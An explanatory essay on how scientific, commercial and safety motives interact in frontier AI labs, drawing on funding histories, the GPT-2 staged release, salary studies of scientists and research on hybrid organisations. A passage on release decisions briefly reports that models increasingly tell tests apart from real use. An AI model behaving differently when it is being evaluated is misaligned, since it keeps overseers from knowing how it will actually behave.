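# Scientific, commercial and safety motives inside AI research organisations

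## What are the three motives, and why do AI labs hold all of them?

Frontier labs are organisations that train artificial intelligence (AI) models at or near the limit of what is currently possible. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta are among the best known. People in these organisations want to make discoveries, sell products and avoid causing harm. These scientific, commercial and safety motives often lead to the same decision. They conflict mainly over whether to publish a result, when to release a model, and how to divide the computing power that all the work depends on.

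### What each motive rewards

The sociologist Robert K. Merton gave the classic account of what scientists expect of one another in *The Normative Structure of Science* (1942), which describes four norms. Universalism means that scientists judge a claim by impersonal criteria, whoever makes it. "Communism", as Merton called it, means that findings belong to the whole community. Disinterestedness means that scientists answer to expert peers who can check their work, so false claims seldom benefit those who make them. Organised skepticism means that scientists suspend judgement and test beliefs against evidence and logic.

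Scientists earn credit for their findings by publishing them for others to use. Merton described this recognition as the only property right scientists have in their discoveries, which explains why they quarrel so often over who came first. Henry Cavendish kept important discoveries to himself, and Merton noted that people admired his talent but disapproved of his silence. The discovery motive therefore gives researchers reason to be first and to publish. Researchers also want to choose their own problems. Yann LeCun, whom Facebook hired in 2013 to run its new AI lab, said in Popular Science's *Inside Facebook’s artificial intelligence lab* that a company needs ambitious long-term goals to attract top talent, and must give people some freedom and be very open about its research.

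Companies earn revenue by offering something that rivals cannot yet match, which favours speed and secrecy. Merton saw that secrecy conflicts with the common ownership of scientific findings, and quoted an American court's view of the inventor: "He may withhold the knowledge of it from the public." AI developers often use that right. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of the field, covers 95 notable models from 2025, and the developers of 80 of them did not release the training code.

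Safety research aims to keep models from causing harm, whether through misuse, error or behaviour their makers did not intend, while capabilities research aims to make models able to do more. A lab that acts on the safety motive tests a model before release, delays the release if the tests go badly, and sometimes withholds the model. The benefit is hard to see because a prevented harm leaves no record, and the lab can't publish it or charge for it. Many companies have written the safety motive into safety frameworks, which are published rules on the tests and protections a model needs before they train it further or release it. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) counted 12 companies that published or updated such a framework in 2025, and found that most risk management in the industry was still voluntary.

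### Where the motives agree and where they conflict

Discovery and commerce fit together better than Merton's contrast suggests. Openness helped Facebook recruit and produced tools the company could use. In its 2018 account of the lab's first five years, Facebook described how a handful of researchers started PyTorch, a software toolkit for building AI models. The company gave the toolkit away and built it into products with billions of users. Similarly, researchers at Google DeepMind invented WaveNet, a program that turns text into speech, and Google used it as the voice of its Assistant.

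Safety can also be profitable, within limits. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, accepts that there can be a profit motive to build safe AI "if the market or fear of costly regulatory action demands it", but argues that fierce competition may distort the calculation. Sales alone will also support some kinds of safety work far better than others, depending on who bears the harm. A business that buys a chatbot has a strong reason to avoid one that insults its customers, but much less reason to pay extra for protection against a model that might help a stranger plan an attack.

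Safety researchers need strong models because some risks appear only in them. When Anthropic raised its first $124 million, it planned to spend the money on "computationally-intensive research" into large systems that people could steer, understand and rely on (Anthropic, 2021). This need is a good argument for access to powerful models but a weaker one for building them, because researchers can study models that another organisation has built. In 2019, for example, OpenAI let four outside research organisations study a language model that it had not yet released. However, OpenAI still had to build that model, and it decided who could see it.

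A lab's interest in scientific discovery is a reason to publish its research, while its commercial and safety motives can both be reasons to withhold it. An outsider who knows only that a lab withheld something cannot tell whether it was protecting the public or its lead over competitors.

Release dates cause a more direct conflict, because testing delays sales. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025, several companies could not rule out, after testing, that their new models would help novices develop biological weapons. Rather than hold the models back or ship them as planned, the companies released them with additional safeguards. Such compromises are getting harder to judge, because models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so the same amount of testing gives a lab less assurance.

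Labs also have to ration compute, the computing power used to train and run models, which is a frontier lab's largest cost. A chip serving customers cannot train the next model or run a safety experiment at the same time. Felstead suggests that labs pool compute for safety work, partly so that this work does not lose priority when compute is scarce.

### Why research labs needed outside capital

In the early 2010s a small team could do leading AI research with modest funding. DeepMind, founded in London in 2010, raised £2 million in an early round, including £1.4 million from the investor Peter Thiel, according to *DeepMind and Google*, an article in the magazine *1843*. OpenAI opened in December 2015 as a nonprofit with $1 billion in pledges and expected to spend only "a tiny fraction of this" over the next few years (OpenAI, 2015).

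Just over three years later, OpenAI gave a very different estimate in its announcement *OpenAI LP* (2019). It explained that the most dramatic AI systems used the most computing power and that it had decided to grow much faster than planned. OpenAI had about 100 people and now needed "billions of dollars" for cloud computing, supercomputers and staff. To raise the money, it created a company in which investors could earn a limited return.

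AI models and the resources used to build them have kept growing. GPT-2, which OpenAI presented in *Better language models and their implications* (2019), had 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. By 2025, according to Stanford HAI, the largest reported counts were near 1 trillion, and training a leading model could take more than 100 days. The world's AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022, or roughly 36 times in three years. AI developers have announced data centre investments worth hundreds of billions of dollars, according to Bengio and colleagues.

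Universities have largely stopped competing at the frontier. Stanford HAI counted 87 notable models from industry in 2025 and one from academia. To stay at the frontier, a lab needs a rich parent company, investors or paying customers, and usually a mixture of these. DeepMind gained a rich parent when Google bought it in 2014, an advantage that OpenAI and Anthropic still lacked when Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (2026) compared the three. Because investors and customers want something for their money, a lab can acquire a commercial motive even if none of its founders had one.

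Some founders had a commercial motive. DeepMind was a for-profit company, and Digital Trends reported in 2014 that its one-page website listed simulations, e-commerce and games as its first commercial applications. *Google buys artificial intelligence firm DeepMind* (AFP, 2014) quotes the website's statement of purpose. *Facebook creating new Research Lab in Artificial Intelligence* (Drobnis, 2013) reproduces LeCun's founding post for the lab that became FAIR (Facebook AI Research). The table lists these statements alongside those of OpenAI and Anthropic.

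| Lab | Start | Early funders | Purpose, in its own words | Document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind | 2010 | Peter Thiel, Founders Fund, Horizons Ventures | "build powerful general-purpose learning algorithms" | Website, January 2014 |
| FAIR | December 2013 | Facebook | "bringing about major advances in Artificial Intelligence" | LeCun's post, December 2013 |
| OpenAI | December 2015 | Sam Altman, Greg Brockman, Elon Musk, Reid Hoffman, Jessica Livingston, Peter Thiel, Amazon Web Services, Infosys, YC Research | "advance digital intelligence in the way that is most likely to benefit humanity" | Founding announcement |
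| Anthropic | 2021 | Jaan Tallinn, James McClave, Dustin Moskovitz, Center for Emerging Risk Research, Eric Schmidt, others | "build more capable, general, and reliable AI systems" | Funding announcement, May 2021 |

Only OpenAI said it had no need to make a financial return. Anthropic introduced itself as "an AI safety and research company" and planned from the start to deploy its systems, though it expected to focus on research in the near term. The familiar story of a pure research group later changed by money therefore fits OpenAI much better than it fits the others.

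Founding statements can also change after publication. *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015) reproduced OpenAI's text on the day it appeared, including the hope that AI would be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely". By June 2026 the version on OpenAI's website lacked the word "safely". Whatever the reason, a historian of OpenAI's purposes should check the date of the copy.

### One decision: the release of GPT-2

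On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, which it had trained to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text. The model wrote coherent paragraphs and set records on several language tests without training for them specifically. Researchers would normally have published such a model in full. OpenAI published a paper and a much smaller version, but withheld the full model, the training data and code.

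OpenAI said it withheld the model for safety reasons, because people might use it to write misleading news, impersonate others, or automate abuse, spam and phishing. It cited its Charter, a 2018 statement of principles, which had predicted that safety and security concerns would reduce its "traditional publishing". OpenAI called the decision an experiment and admitted that it was not sure the decision was right. It knew that other researchers had the skill to reproduce the model, but expected that withholding it would limit how many did so at first and give the field time for discussion.

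MIT Technology Review later noted that the February version was only 8% the size of the full one. In May OpenAI released a model of 345 million parameters, shared larger ones with partners in AI and security, and began calling its approach "staged release". In August it released a model of 774 million parameters and reported some findings. Researchers at Cornell had shown people articles written by GPT-2 and selected by a human, and 72% of one group found them credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. Software for detecting machine-written text reached an accuracy in the low to mid 90s per cent, but OpenAI thought a working system would need at least 99.9%.

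OpenAI wrote that such results made it more cautious about releasing language models, yet it released the full model in November. By then, more alternatives existed. OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and the chipmaker NVIDIA had trained a model more than five times as large. Withholding a model protects the public less as rivals become able to build the same thing, and OpenAI had already listed replication by others among its considerations in May.

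All three motives appear in this history. The paper earned scientific credit, although outsiders could not at first check the largest model, and Merton's norms require that they be able to. The delay gave safety researchers nine months to study a risk before it was fully public. The commercial motive is harder to trace. In March 2019, a month after the announcement, OpenAI said that it was focusing "exclusively on developing new AI technologies, not commercial products". Still, it was about to raise a great deal of money, and a model supposedly too risky to release attracts attention; the February post ended with an invitation to apply for jobs. But OpenAI eventually gave the full model away, which counts against the cynical reading that the delay was for publicity. It explained that it wanted to leave the field a complete test case, even though larger models were already available elsewhere.

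Opinion on staged release remained divided. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) records both the debate over GPT-2 and later recommendations of the method. Staged release also requires a lab to keep the model secret between stages, and the paper describes a case where this failed. In 2022, Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion through a hosted service before releasing the model itself, and the model leaked after 12 days.

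### Motives, goals and conduct

A researcher's motives, an organisation's aims and the organisation's actions are separate matters. Merton warned against confusing "institutional and motivational levels of analysis". His example was fraud, which he believed to be very rare in science. He thought scientists more plausibly behaved well because other experts checked their results than because of the good character some people credited, and he found no satisfactory evidence that scientists were more honest than anyone else. Hillmert (2021), in *Normative Structure of Social Science*, likewise reads disinterestedness as a feature of the institution, not the person.

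It is also hard to infer an AI lab's motives from its actions. A company that tests its models thoroughly may employ unusually careful people, or it may fear a lawsuit. One that stops publishing may still employ many scientists who want to publish but whose managers won't let them. Seven people signed the original GPT-2 announcement, and each could have had a different reason for agreeing with the decision it announced. Two of them, Dario and Daniela Amodei, were leading Anthropic by May 2021.

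Asking people about their motives is of limited use, because people also state their purpose for other reasons. OpenAI's founders wrote in 2015 that they hoped their goal and structure would matter most "to the best in the field", which was a sincere hope, a recruiting pitch, or both. Choices that involve a sacrifice are better evidence. A company that delays a product while a rival sells one has given up revenue for some reason, and a researcher who accepts a lower salary in order to publish shows that publishing matters more to them than the extra pay.

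## Do researchers give up pay in order to do science?

Economists have tried to measure how much salary researchers will give up for their "taste for science", the value they put, apart from pay, on choosing problems and publishing results. The best-known estimate comes from biology and predates every frontier AI lab.

### Comparing offers to the same person

Simply comparing salaries at firms that let researchers publish with salaries at firms that don't can't show whether researchers give up pay to do science. Firms that allow publishing tend to employ abler scientists, who command high pay anywhere, and this can hide the pay they give up to publish.

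Stern (2004), in *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?*, got round this problem by comparing different offers to the same person. In 1998 and 1999 Stern surveyed biologists with doctorates who were looking for permanent research jobs, and analysed the 66 who had more than one research offer, with 166 offers between them. The statistical model gave each biologist a "fixed effect", a baseline that accounts for whatever stays the same across that person's offers, including ability. Differences in ability therefore can't explain why one of a person's offers paid more than another.

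Comparing average pay across researchers can hide what an individual gives up to publish. In an invented example, Ana, an outstanding biologist, is offered $80,000 by a firm that forbids publishing and $60,000 by one that allows it. Ben, a weaker candidate, is offered $52,000 and $48,000 by firms that forbid it. The three offers that forbid publishing average $60,000, the same as the offer that allows it, so publishing seems to cost nothing. But Ana would give up $20,000, or 25%, by choosing the job that lets her publish. Ben's offers can't be used to measure the cost of publishing because neither job allows it.

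Stern's data followed this pattern. Offers that allowed publishing paid about 3% more without fixed effects, a difference too small to distinguish from zero, but about 27% less with them. The 1999 working paper summarised the discount as 25%. The abstract of the 2004 published version, *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?*, keeps the conclusion but gives no percentage. Aghion, Dewatripont and Stein (2008), in *Academic freedom, private-sector focus, and the process of innovation*, put the published estimates at roughly 20–30% of salary.

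When Stern left out academic offers, the discount fell to about 14% and was only marginally significant. This smaller figure is more relevant to someone choosing between two companies. About 91% of the offers allowed publishing, so the estimate depends on roughly ten that did not. Other measures also suggest a discount. Offers that let biologists continue their current research paid about 25% less, although this gap also shrank once Stern allowed for the type of employer and other terms of the offer.

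The discount may understate how much scientists value publishing. Firms that take part in open science can learn of discoveries sooner and may share the gain with their researchers through higher pay. Stern's figure is the net result of this effect, which raises salaries, and the taste for science, which lowers them.

### Scientists who would give up publishing for nothing

An average can hide scientists who would give up no pay. In *The Price of Silence*, Roach and Sauermann (2011) asked 1,400 junior life scientists for the lowest salary they would accept in industrial research jobs that differed only in the freedom to publish. The answers varied widely. Some scientists would give up publishing for no extra pay, and some seemed to regard it as a burden.

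Sauermann and Roach (2014), in *Not all scientists pay to be scientists*, extended the work to more than 1,900 doctoral candidates in science and engineering. Over a third of those most likely to seek industrial research jobs would give up publishing without extra pay, while some candidates would not give it up for almost any amount. The candidates were answering hypothetical questions, whereas Stern's biologists had real offers, but their answers show how much individuals differ, which an average discount does not.

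The extra pay scientists want in return for not publishing also depends on why they publish. Those who published mainly to advance their careers asked for less than those who wanted to advance knowledge, even when both groups cared equally about publishing. A higher salary can presumably make up for much of the career benefit of publishing, but it cannot make a finding public. Sauermann and Roach add that scientists who accept less pay now to build a reputation may demand more later, or leave, so the employer's savings may be temporary.

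Abler scientists put a higher price on being able to publish, but they are not cheap to hire, even for firms that allow it. Sauermann and Roach (2011), in *Not All Scientists pay to be Scientists*, found that abler scientists expected higher salaries whether or not they could publish. A secretive firm can save money by hiring people who don't care about publishing, but it risks hiring weaker scientists.

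Companies and universities also attract different people. *Twins or Strangers?* (Sauermann and Stephan, 2010) uses a 2003 American survey to compare 5,018 scientists who held doctorates.

| Share of scientists | In companies | In universities |
|---|---|---|
| Mainly doing basic research | 6% | 70% |
| Rate independence "very important" | 61% | 81% |
| "Very satisfied" with their independence | 51% | 78% |
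| Published in the past five years | 62% | 92% |
| Applied for a patent in the past five years | 50% | 16% |

The company scientists earned about $25,000 a year more. Many of them cared less about freedom in the first place, so the extra pay was not simply compensation for losing it. They also kept some freedom. Most had published, and about half were very satisfied with their independence.

Some scientists accept lower pay for benefits other than publishing. *Can Early-Stage Startups Hire Talented Scientists and Engineers?* (Roach and Sauermann, 2022) followed 2,394 people from doctoral study into their first jobs in industry. Those who joined young startups started on about 17% less than comparable graduates at established firms. The gap was widest for the most able graduates, judged by the ranking of their university departments. ESMT Berlin's *Talented scientists and engineers join technology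 startups for love of the job* puts it at roughly 20% for this group. These graduates valued autonomy and the chance to work on cutting-edge technology. The researchers had asked about career preferences years earlier, so the graduates could not have invented a liking for startups to justify a low salary. But the study excludes well-funded ventures that can compete on pay, so it is weak evidence about a frontier lab with billions of dollars.

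### Why early work suits universities

Aghion and colleagues built a model that assumes scientists want to control their own research. In the model, an idea must pass through several stages before it becomes a product. At each stage, a scientist can take a practical route, which may move the idea forward, or an alternative that may be more interesting. A university lets the scientist choose, while a firm insists on the practical route and must pay extra because the scientist may dislike it.

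Suppose a scientist will work for $50,000 if free to choose their research route. They would dislike having to take the less appealing route as much as losing $150,000, and there is an even chance that the practical route will be the less appealing one. A firm that requires the practical route must therefore offer $50,000 plus half of $150,000, or $125,000. A university that leaves the choice to the scientist pays $50,000, but the scientist takes the practical route only half the time.

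At an early stage, one scientist's work on the practical route might be worth $120,000 on average, after allowing for the chance of failure. The firm loses $5,000. The university gets half the value, $60,000, and pays a salary of $50,000, so it gains $10,000. Near the end, when the same work might be worth $1 million, the firm gains $875,000 and the university $450,000. Universities therefore do better with early work and firms with late work. In this example, their gains are equal when the work is worth $150,000.

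A firm could promise scientists the same freedom as a university, but they have reason to doubt the promise because the firm can redirect their work once they have joined, for example by buying only the equipment that suits the projects it wants. Some firms do allow personal projects; Aghion and colleagues mention that 3M and Google apparently gave certain employees a day a week. In an extended version of the model, managers must work to learn enough to overrule their scientists. That effort becomes more worthwhile as the payoff approaches, so the firm becomes more controlling. A lab could therefore restrict its researchers' choices as its work neared the market, even if everyone's motives stayed the same.

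The theory assumes that scientists generally value control, but the surveys show that some value it far more than others. Stern's discount may understate the advantage of universities, though, because scientists who would not join a firm at any salary are unlikely to have company offers to compare.

### What AI companies pay

Stern found his discount among biologists, and *The Price of Silence* covers only life scientists. Sauermann and Stephan advise caution in generalising from the life sciences, where many of the differences between companies and universities were smaller than in the physical sciences. The sums are also very different from those in AI. The average salary offer in Stern's sample was about $62,000.

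Competition for the most sought-after AI researchers pushed pay packages into the hundreds of millions of dollars in 2025, according to *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026). The most famous figure, a signing bonus of up to $100 million from Meta, is disputed. *AI 人才的天价年薪，定价权握在买方账本手里* (宁, 2026), a Chinese commentary on AI pay, reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, publicly confirmed that Meta was making offers. Anthropic co-founder Ben Mann also confirmed the sums and called them cheap compared with the value the companies were creating. Meta spokesman Andy Stone denied that anyone had received a $100 million signing bonus and said the number combined several kinds of pay.

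Chinese companies also raised pay, though not for everyone. Wei Xiaokang, a former recruiter for the technology companies ByteDance and Meituan, said in an interview reported by 凤凰网's *前字节、美团招聘负责人：给顶尖大模型人才开1亿元年薪“不贵”* (2026) that new PhDs without experience could earn 3 to 4 million yuan a year in 2023 and 2024. According to Wei, a very few people received packages of around 100 million yuan (about $14 million) in 2025, but by 2026 some graduates with papers at top conferences and internships at leading AI companies could not get a job interview. ChinaTechNews' *Senior AI Talent Leaves China's Tech Giants in Wave of 100-Plus Moves* (2026) put top annual packages at 20 million yuan ($2.78 million), so the 100 million yuan deals look exceptional.

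Wei did not think 100 million yuan was expensive, because companies spend tens of billions on training models and a more efficient team could decide whether a model succeeds. 宁 likewise argues that companies base their bids on what they would lose if a rival hired that person. Both explanations are that pay rose because researchers became more valuable to companies, which could happen even if what the researchers wanted stayed the same.

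Neither pay figures nor the available hiring counts show how many researchers left universities. 宁 cites data from People in AI, which tracks job moves, showing that Meta hired 778 research scientists in one year and lost 785. Those totals do not show how many of the hires came from universities and how many from rival companies. They suggest that high pay attracts people more easily than it keeps them, although some may have left for even more money.

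The better evidence on how researchers choose between universities and companies covers science and engineering as a whole. *A revealed preference analysis of PhD students’ choices over employment outcomes* examined graduates of two major European universities. In years with many graduates, the most desirable jobs are harder to get or less well rewarded, so a smaller share of graduates takes them. Judging by which jobs lost share in those years, graduates valued highly ranked universities and research-intensive companies equally. If AI researchers are similar, many of them never needed a large bonus to accept a job at a company.

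### Did money replace the taste for science, or did compute become part of it?

Very high salaries are poor evidence that researchers moved into companies because money displaced their taste for science. A researcher who would give up 25% of their pay in order to publish would find a $75,000 job with publishing and a $100,000 job without it equally attractive. If the second job paid $1 million instead, they would take it, even if their taste for science had not changed. To show that this taste had weakened, a study would have to find that researchers now ask for less extra pay to give up publishing than they did before.

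Pay also stops being the deciding factor when every employer competing for someone offers a lot. IT之家's *硅谷AI抢人大战，光砸钱已经不够用了* (2026), relaying a Business Insider report, describes engineers who receive several huge offers at once and may then choose based on the company's mission, the team and whether they feel understood. Much of this account comes from the head of recruiting at Cursor, a maker of AI coding tools, who has an interest in presenting jobs as more than a salary. Still, it fits the startup study, in which able graduates chose autonomy over higher pay.

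The other explanation is that researchers went where the computing power was. Studying how the largest models behave requires machines that can run them, and companies now build nearly all of those models. Even before the current boom, Roach and Sauermann (2010) found in *A taste for science?* that doctoral students who preferred industry cared more about salary and access to resources than those who preferred universities, and had a weaker taste for science. This suggests that the people who want better tools are often not the same people who want academic freedom.

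Stern found no sign that biologists accept lower pay for better equipment. Across all job offers, better equipment went with higher salaries, and among non-academic offers the two had no clear relationship. This may not hold for AI researchers, because some questions about frontier models are impossible to study without a great deal of compute, whereas a biologist could do respectable work without the newest equipment.

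Adding the cost of compute to Aghion and colleagues' model shows how strongly that cost could favour companies. In the example above, the university can cover its costs and do better than the firm only when the work is worth between $100,000 and $150,000. If each attempt also needs $25,000 of compute, the university must earn back $75,000 from half the value, so the work has to be worth at least $150,000. At $150,000 the firm does just as well, and above that it does better. Any larger compute bill removes the university's advantage unless someone else pays it, and the university's lower salaries matter much less when salaries are a small part of the cost.

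Access to compute also raises a researcher's future pay, so it is hard to separate from money as a motive. 智能涌现's *从实习生日薪5000，到上亿年薪，AI人才争夺陷入疯狂*, a Chinese report on the hiring race, explains that only a few leading companies and labs have enough compute and data for people to gain experience with very large training runs. One headhunter it quotes believes that only about 200 people in China can lead such work. A researcher may join a lab for its compute out of curiosity, to become one of those 200, or both. Access to compute does not keep everyone at the leading firms, however. ChinaTechNews reports that more than 100 senior engineers and executives left China's leading internet firms within a year, some for rival labs and others to found specialised startups or bring AI into traditional industries.

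Access to compute better explains the choices of researchers whose questions require frontier models, and money better explains the choices of those who would have been content with either kind of work. A lab's culture can also change without anyone changing their mind, because a lab that becomes more secretive can hire people who never cared much about publishing. Such a lab will have the most trouble hiring the most able scientists, who demand the most pay in return for not publishing and have bargaining power because they are scarce.

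## Have older organisations with mixed purposes stayed stable?

Companies employed scientists long before AI labs existed, so there is a good record of how science and commerce coexist in one organisation. The closest comparison for the safety motive is organisations that combine a social purpose with a business. Many organisations of both kinds have lasted for decades, but some survived by giving up one of their purposes. For example, a company can prosper for years after it closes its research laboratory.

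### Industrial laboratories

Managers direct scientists' work towards the company's goals, but scientists expect independence as professionals. *The Management of Scientific Manpower* describes this as a state of conflict. Kornhauser's *Scientists in industry* (1962) has a more hopeful subtitle, "conflict and accommodation". One common accommodation was the dual ladder, which let scientists rise in pay and rank without becoming managers.

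Conflict between scientists and managers could be mild. *Conditions of Strain and Accommodation in Industrial Research Organizations (1965)* examines a laboratory where only two of seven expected sources of strain between them appeared, probably in part because their roles were clearly separated and they had similar backgrounds and attitudes. However, this was a single laboratory, and good relations within it would not have protected its budget.

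Bell Labs, the research arm of the telephone company AT&T, is a famous example of open-ended science funded by a company. Its researchers invented the transistor and published widely. AT&T could afford this because it had a regulated monopoly on most American telephone service, so customers could not switch to a cheaper rival that did no research. Regulators let it charge prices that covered its costs, and its local telephone companies helped fund the research by paying it a share of their revenue.

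AT&T also had less reason than most companies to keep its discoveries to itself. Under a 1956 antitrust settlement, it had to license its existing patents and stay out of most businesses other than communications. Another settlement broke up the monopoly in 1984, and the local telephone companies stopped paying for AT&T's research. This ended the protected income, though the scientists' motives need not have changed.

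Many other American companies were also retreating from science. In *The decline of science in corporate R&D*, Arora, Belenzon and Patacconi matched 452,297 scientific articles from 1980 to 2006 to more than 4,000 listed companies that did research and held patents. Among companies that published, the average number of papers fell by about 60%, while average patenting roughly doubled.

New companies that did little science account for part of the fall. But companies that were already publishing in the early 1980s cut back too, by about a quarter per decade, from roughly 19 papers a year to 14. They cut most in leading journals, while the number of papers in the least influential journals hardly changed. IBM's annual papers fell from 1,212 in 1992 to 602 in 2006, while its annual patents rose from 853 to 3,626.

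To find out why, Arora and colleagues estimated how much of a company's stock-market value was associated with its accumulated publications. For companies with established research programmes, each publication was associated with about $900,000 of market value in the 1980s, but only about $295,000 by the end of the 1990s. The value associated with patents showed no such decline.

Companies' existing research expertise lost value, so Arora and colleagues tentatively concluded that companies were gaining less from doing research themselves. If research had only become more expensive, companies would also have done less of it, but their existing expertise would have gained value, as old houses do when building new ones costs more.

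Two findings suggest that companies did not simply keep up their research and publish less of it. First, publications fell most steeply in leading journals, which tend to carry more basic work, whereas a secretive company would presumably hold back its applied findings first. Second, companies that bought other firms stopped paying extra for scientific ability, though they would still have paid for it if they had wanted the science and planned to keep it secret. In a sample of 26,884 acquisitions, a target's publications raised its price in the earlier years but had almost no effect later, while patents kept their value.

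Science remained useful to inventors. Patents cited scientific papers more often over time, and the papers they cited were no older than before. The change was in who could profit from a discovery. Researchers at Xerox invented the graphical user interface, the windows and icons of a modern computer, but Apple and Microsoft made the money from it. Companies could also increasingly buy inventions from universities and startups. An earlier version of the study, *Killing the Golden Goose* (2015), linked the decline to globalisation and to companies concentrating on fewer businesses. The later version discusses these causes but does not test them.

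Drug companies were a partial exception. They published more papers, though fewer in leading journals, and the market value of their publications showed no clear decline. New drugs often build directly on research, and patents protect them well. Frontier labs resemble drug companies in the first respect, because their research directly produces what they sell. This gives them a stronger reason than Xerox had to keep paying for research, but not necessarily for research that rivals can use.

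### When mixed purposes cause conflict

A hybrid organisation pursues a social or scientific purpose together with a commercial one. Battilana, Besharov and Mitzinneck point out in *On Hybrids and Hybrid Organizing* that hybrids have existed for centuries in health and education. Researchers who study hybrids use the term "institutional logics" for shared beliefs about what an organisation should aim for and how it should pursue those aims. A banker and a social worker, for example, may judge the same loan by different standards.

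*Multiple Institutional Logics in Organizations* (Besharov and Smith, 2014) proposes a framework to explain why some mixtures of purposes cause more trouble than others. It sorts them into four types using two dimensions, compatibility and centrality. Compatibility is the extent to which the purposes call for consistent actions that reinforce each other. Centrality is the extent to which the organisation treats the purposes as equally valid and relevant to its work.

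| | High compatibility | Low compatibility |
|---|---|---|
| **Several purposes are central** | Aligned: little conflict | Contested: extensive conflict |
| **One purpose is central** | Dominant: almost no conflict | Estranged: moderate conflict |

A frontier lab that takes safety seriously mainly fits the contested type. All three motives are central because the same model is a scientific result, a product and a possible source of harm. How compatible the motives are depends on the decision being made. Customers and safety researchers both want a model that follows instructions reliably, but they can clash over release dates and compute. A lab that treats safety as a side concern is closer to the estranged type, or to the dominant type if its safety work rarely interferes with sales.

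Labs can also move from one type to another. Looking back on their framework in *Reflections on the 2024 AMR Decade Award* (2025), Besharov and Smith noted that later research had paid more attention to change over time. A contested lab could become calmer because customers or regulators began to demand careful testing, which would make safety and sales more compatible. It could also become calmer by moving safety staff into a separate team that can comment on releases but not delay them. Outsiders might see the same drop in conflict in both cases, but in the second the safety motive would have lost much of its influence.

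Organisations can last even when their members disagree about their purpose. *God at Work* (Gümüsay, Smets and Morris, 2020) is a 24-month study of the opening of KT Bank, the first Islamic bank in Germany. Islamic banking forbids interest, which conventional banks depend on, and the employees disagreed about how faith and business should fit together. The bank used words and images that people could read in more than one way, rather than imposing one answer. Employees used different times, places and languages to keep religious and commercial activities apart.

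A mission to build "beneficial" AI also lets people with quite different worries work together in a lab. But the lab has to choose one release date for each model, so employees can't each strike their own balance between speed and caution. Vague wording in the mission may only postpone the argument until the lab has to choose that date.

### Two Bolivian banks

*Building Sustainable Hybrid Organizations* (Battilana and Dorado, 2010), the best-known study of hiring in hybrid organisations, compares two Bolivian microfinance banks, Banco Solidario (BancoSol) and Caja de Ahorro y Préstamo Los Andes. Both had to make small loans to poor entrepreneurs whom ordinary banks ignored and still earn enough to survive.

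BancoSol grew out of a nonprofit that could not keep up with demand for loans. It became a regulated commercial bank in 1992 and hired people from both social work and business. Its first chief executive, Francisco Otero, described the plan as "converting social workers into bankers and bankers into social workers". Battilana and three co-authors write in the Stanford Social Innovation Review that, despite the training, the two groups resented each other and fought so constantly that the bank could hardly operate. Each group had arrived with settled ideas about how to do the job. According to *Turning a Profit by Helping the Poor*, in the same magazine, politically radical social workers had not expected to work in a bank, and bankers had not expected to hold meetings in a crowded market.

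Los Andes opened three years later and learned from this. It hired college graduates with almost no work experience and trained them as microfinance loan officers from the start, so they had no earlier profession to defend. It based their pay on both the number and quality of their loans. Los Andes grew more slowly at first, but its approach proved more sustainable, and BancoSol later adopted a similar one.

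Battilana and Dorado concluded that a new kind of hybrid organisation needs a shared identity that balances its purposes, and that hiring and training are crucial early ways to create one. They also found limits to how much these policies can reduce tension. They studied only two banks, and Los Andes could learn from BancoSol's mistakes. Los Andes's pay system may also have helped as much as its hiring.

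BancoSol kept its social purpose of serving poor borrowers despite fierce conflict among its staff. Its average loan had grown, which can be a sign of mission drift, where decisions gradually move away from the founding purpose while the stated purpose stays much the same. But Gonzalez-Vega (1996), in *BancoSol*, examined the reasons for the larger loans and concluded that no such drift had occurred. Conversely, the staff of an AI lab could get along because the people who cared most about safety had left, even as the lab drifted from its purpose.

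### Conditions for stability

The laboratories and the banks suggest several conditions for stability that outsiders could check at an AI lab. One is protected income. Bell Labs could plan for the long term because its money did not depend on beating a competitor that year. A generous budget for safety and open research in a good year is little evidence of such protection, so the test is whether money and compute for that work fall faster than the rest of the budget when sales disappoint or a rival pulls ahead.

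A separate source of income can help, but it also carries risks. Mobile School, a Belgian nonprofit that brings educational materials to children living on the streets, gets money from Streetwize, a consulting business. The founder, Arnoud Raskin, worried that the two would become disconnected, according to the Stanford Social Innovation Review. If a business earns nearly all the money, its managers may also come to expect to make most of the decisions.

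Protected income therefore needs control rights, which give someone the legal power to defend the non-commercial purpose. These rights vary greatly in strength. Directors of an American benefit corporation must consider a social purpose when they make decisions, but they can consider a risk and still accept it. A British community interest company faces firmer limits, because the law caps its dividends and reserves its assets for the community's benefit. Embrace, a nonprofit that developed a low-cost incubator for premature babies, set up a company to raise capital and kept a stake that gave it power over the company's activities.

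Formal rights can still go unused. Mair, Mayer and Lutz (2015), in *Navigating Institutional Plurality*, surveyed 70 social enterprises and found that some put a single purpose first in their governance. For an AI lab, the telling evidence would be a case where the board or another body used its power even though the lab lost significant revenue as a result, and its members kept their seats afterwards.

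Hiring matters because people bring their old loyalties. A lab that recruits safety researchers and sales staff separately, trains them separately and promotes them by different standards is repeating what BancoSol did. Outsiders could check whether senior staff have worked on both sides and whether most of those who leave come from one side. A shared culture may also need an agreed order of priorities. *Organizing logic multiplicity in hybrid organizations* (Pinz, Englert and Helmig, 2024), a study of 14 nonprofit microfinance organisations in Peru and Bolivia, found that the successful ones ranked their goals and made clear which were ends and which were means.

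The evidence that culture keeps mixed-purpose organisations stable is weaker than it looks. Pinz and colleagues chose only organisations that had survived for at least ten years, partly because data on failures were hard to get, and failed organisations may have had similar cultures. Siwale (2021), in *Failure of Hybrid Organizations*, describes a microfinance organisation that adapted in much the same ways as successful hybrids and finds that these adaptations eventually contributed to its failure.

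Organisations also need measures of the non-commercial goal, because people tend to work towards whatever earns a reward. In 1989 IBM began requiring its scientists to earn 25–50% of their performance points through patents. Patenting rose sharply, and the company published fewer technical disclosures, its reports of smaller research findings. IBM was making its research more commercial at the same time, so the requirement may not explain the whole change.

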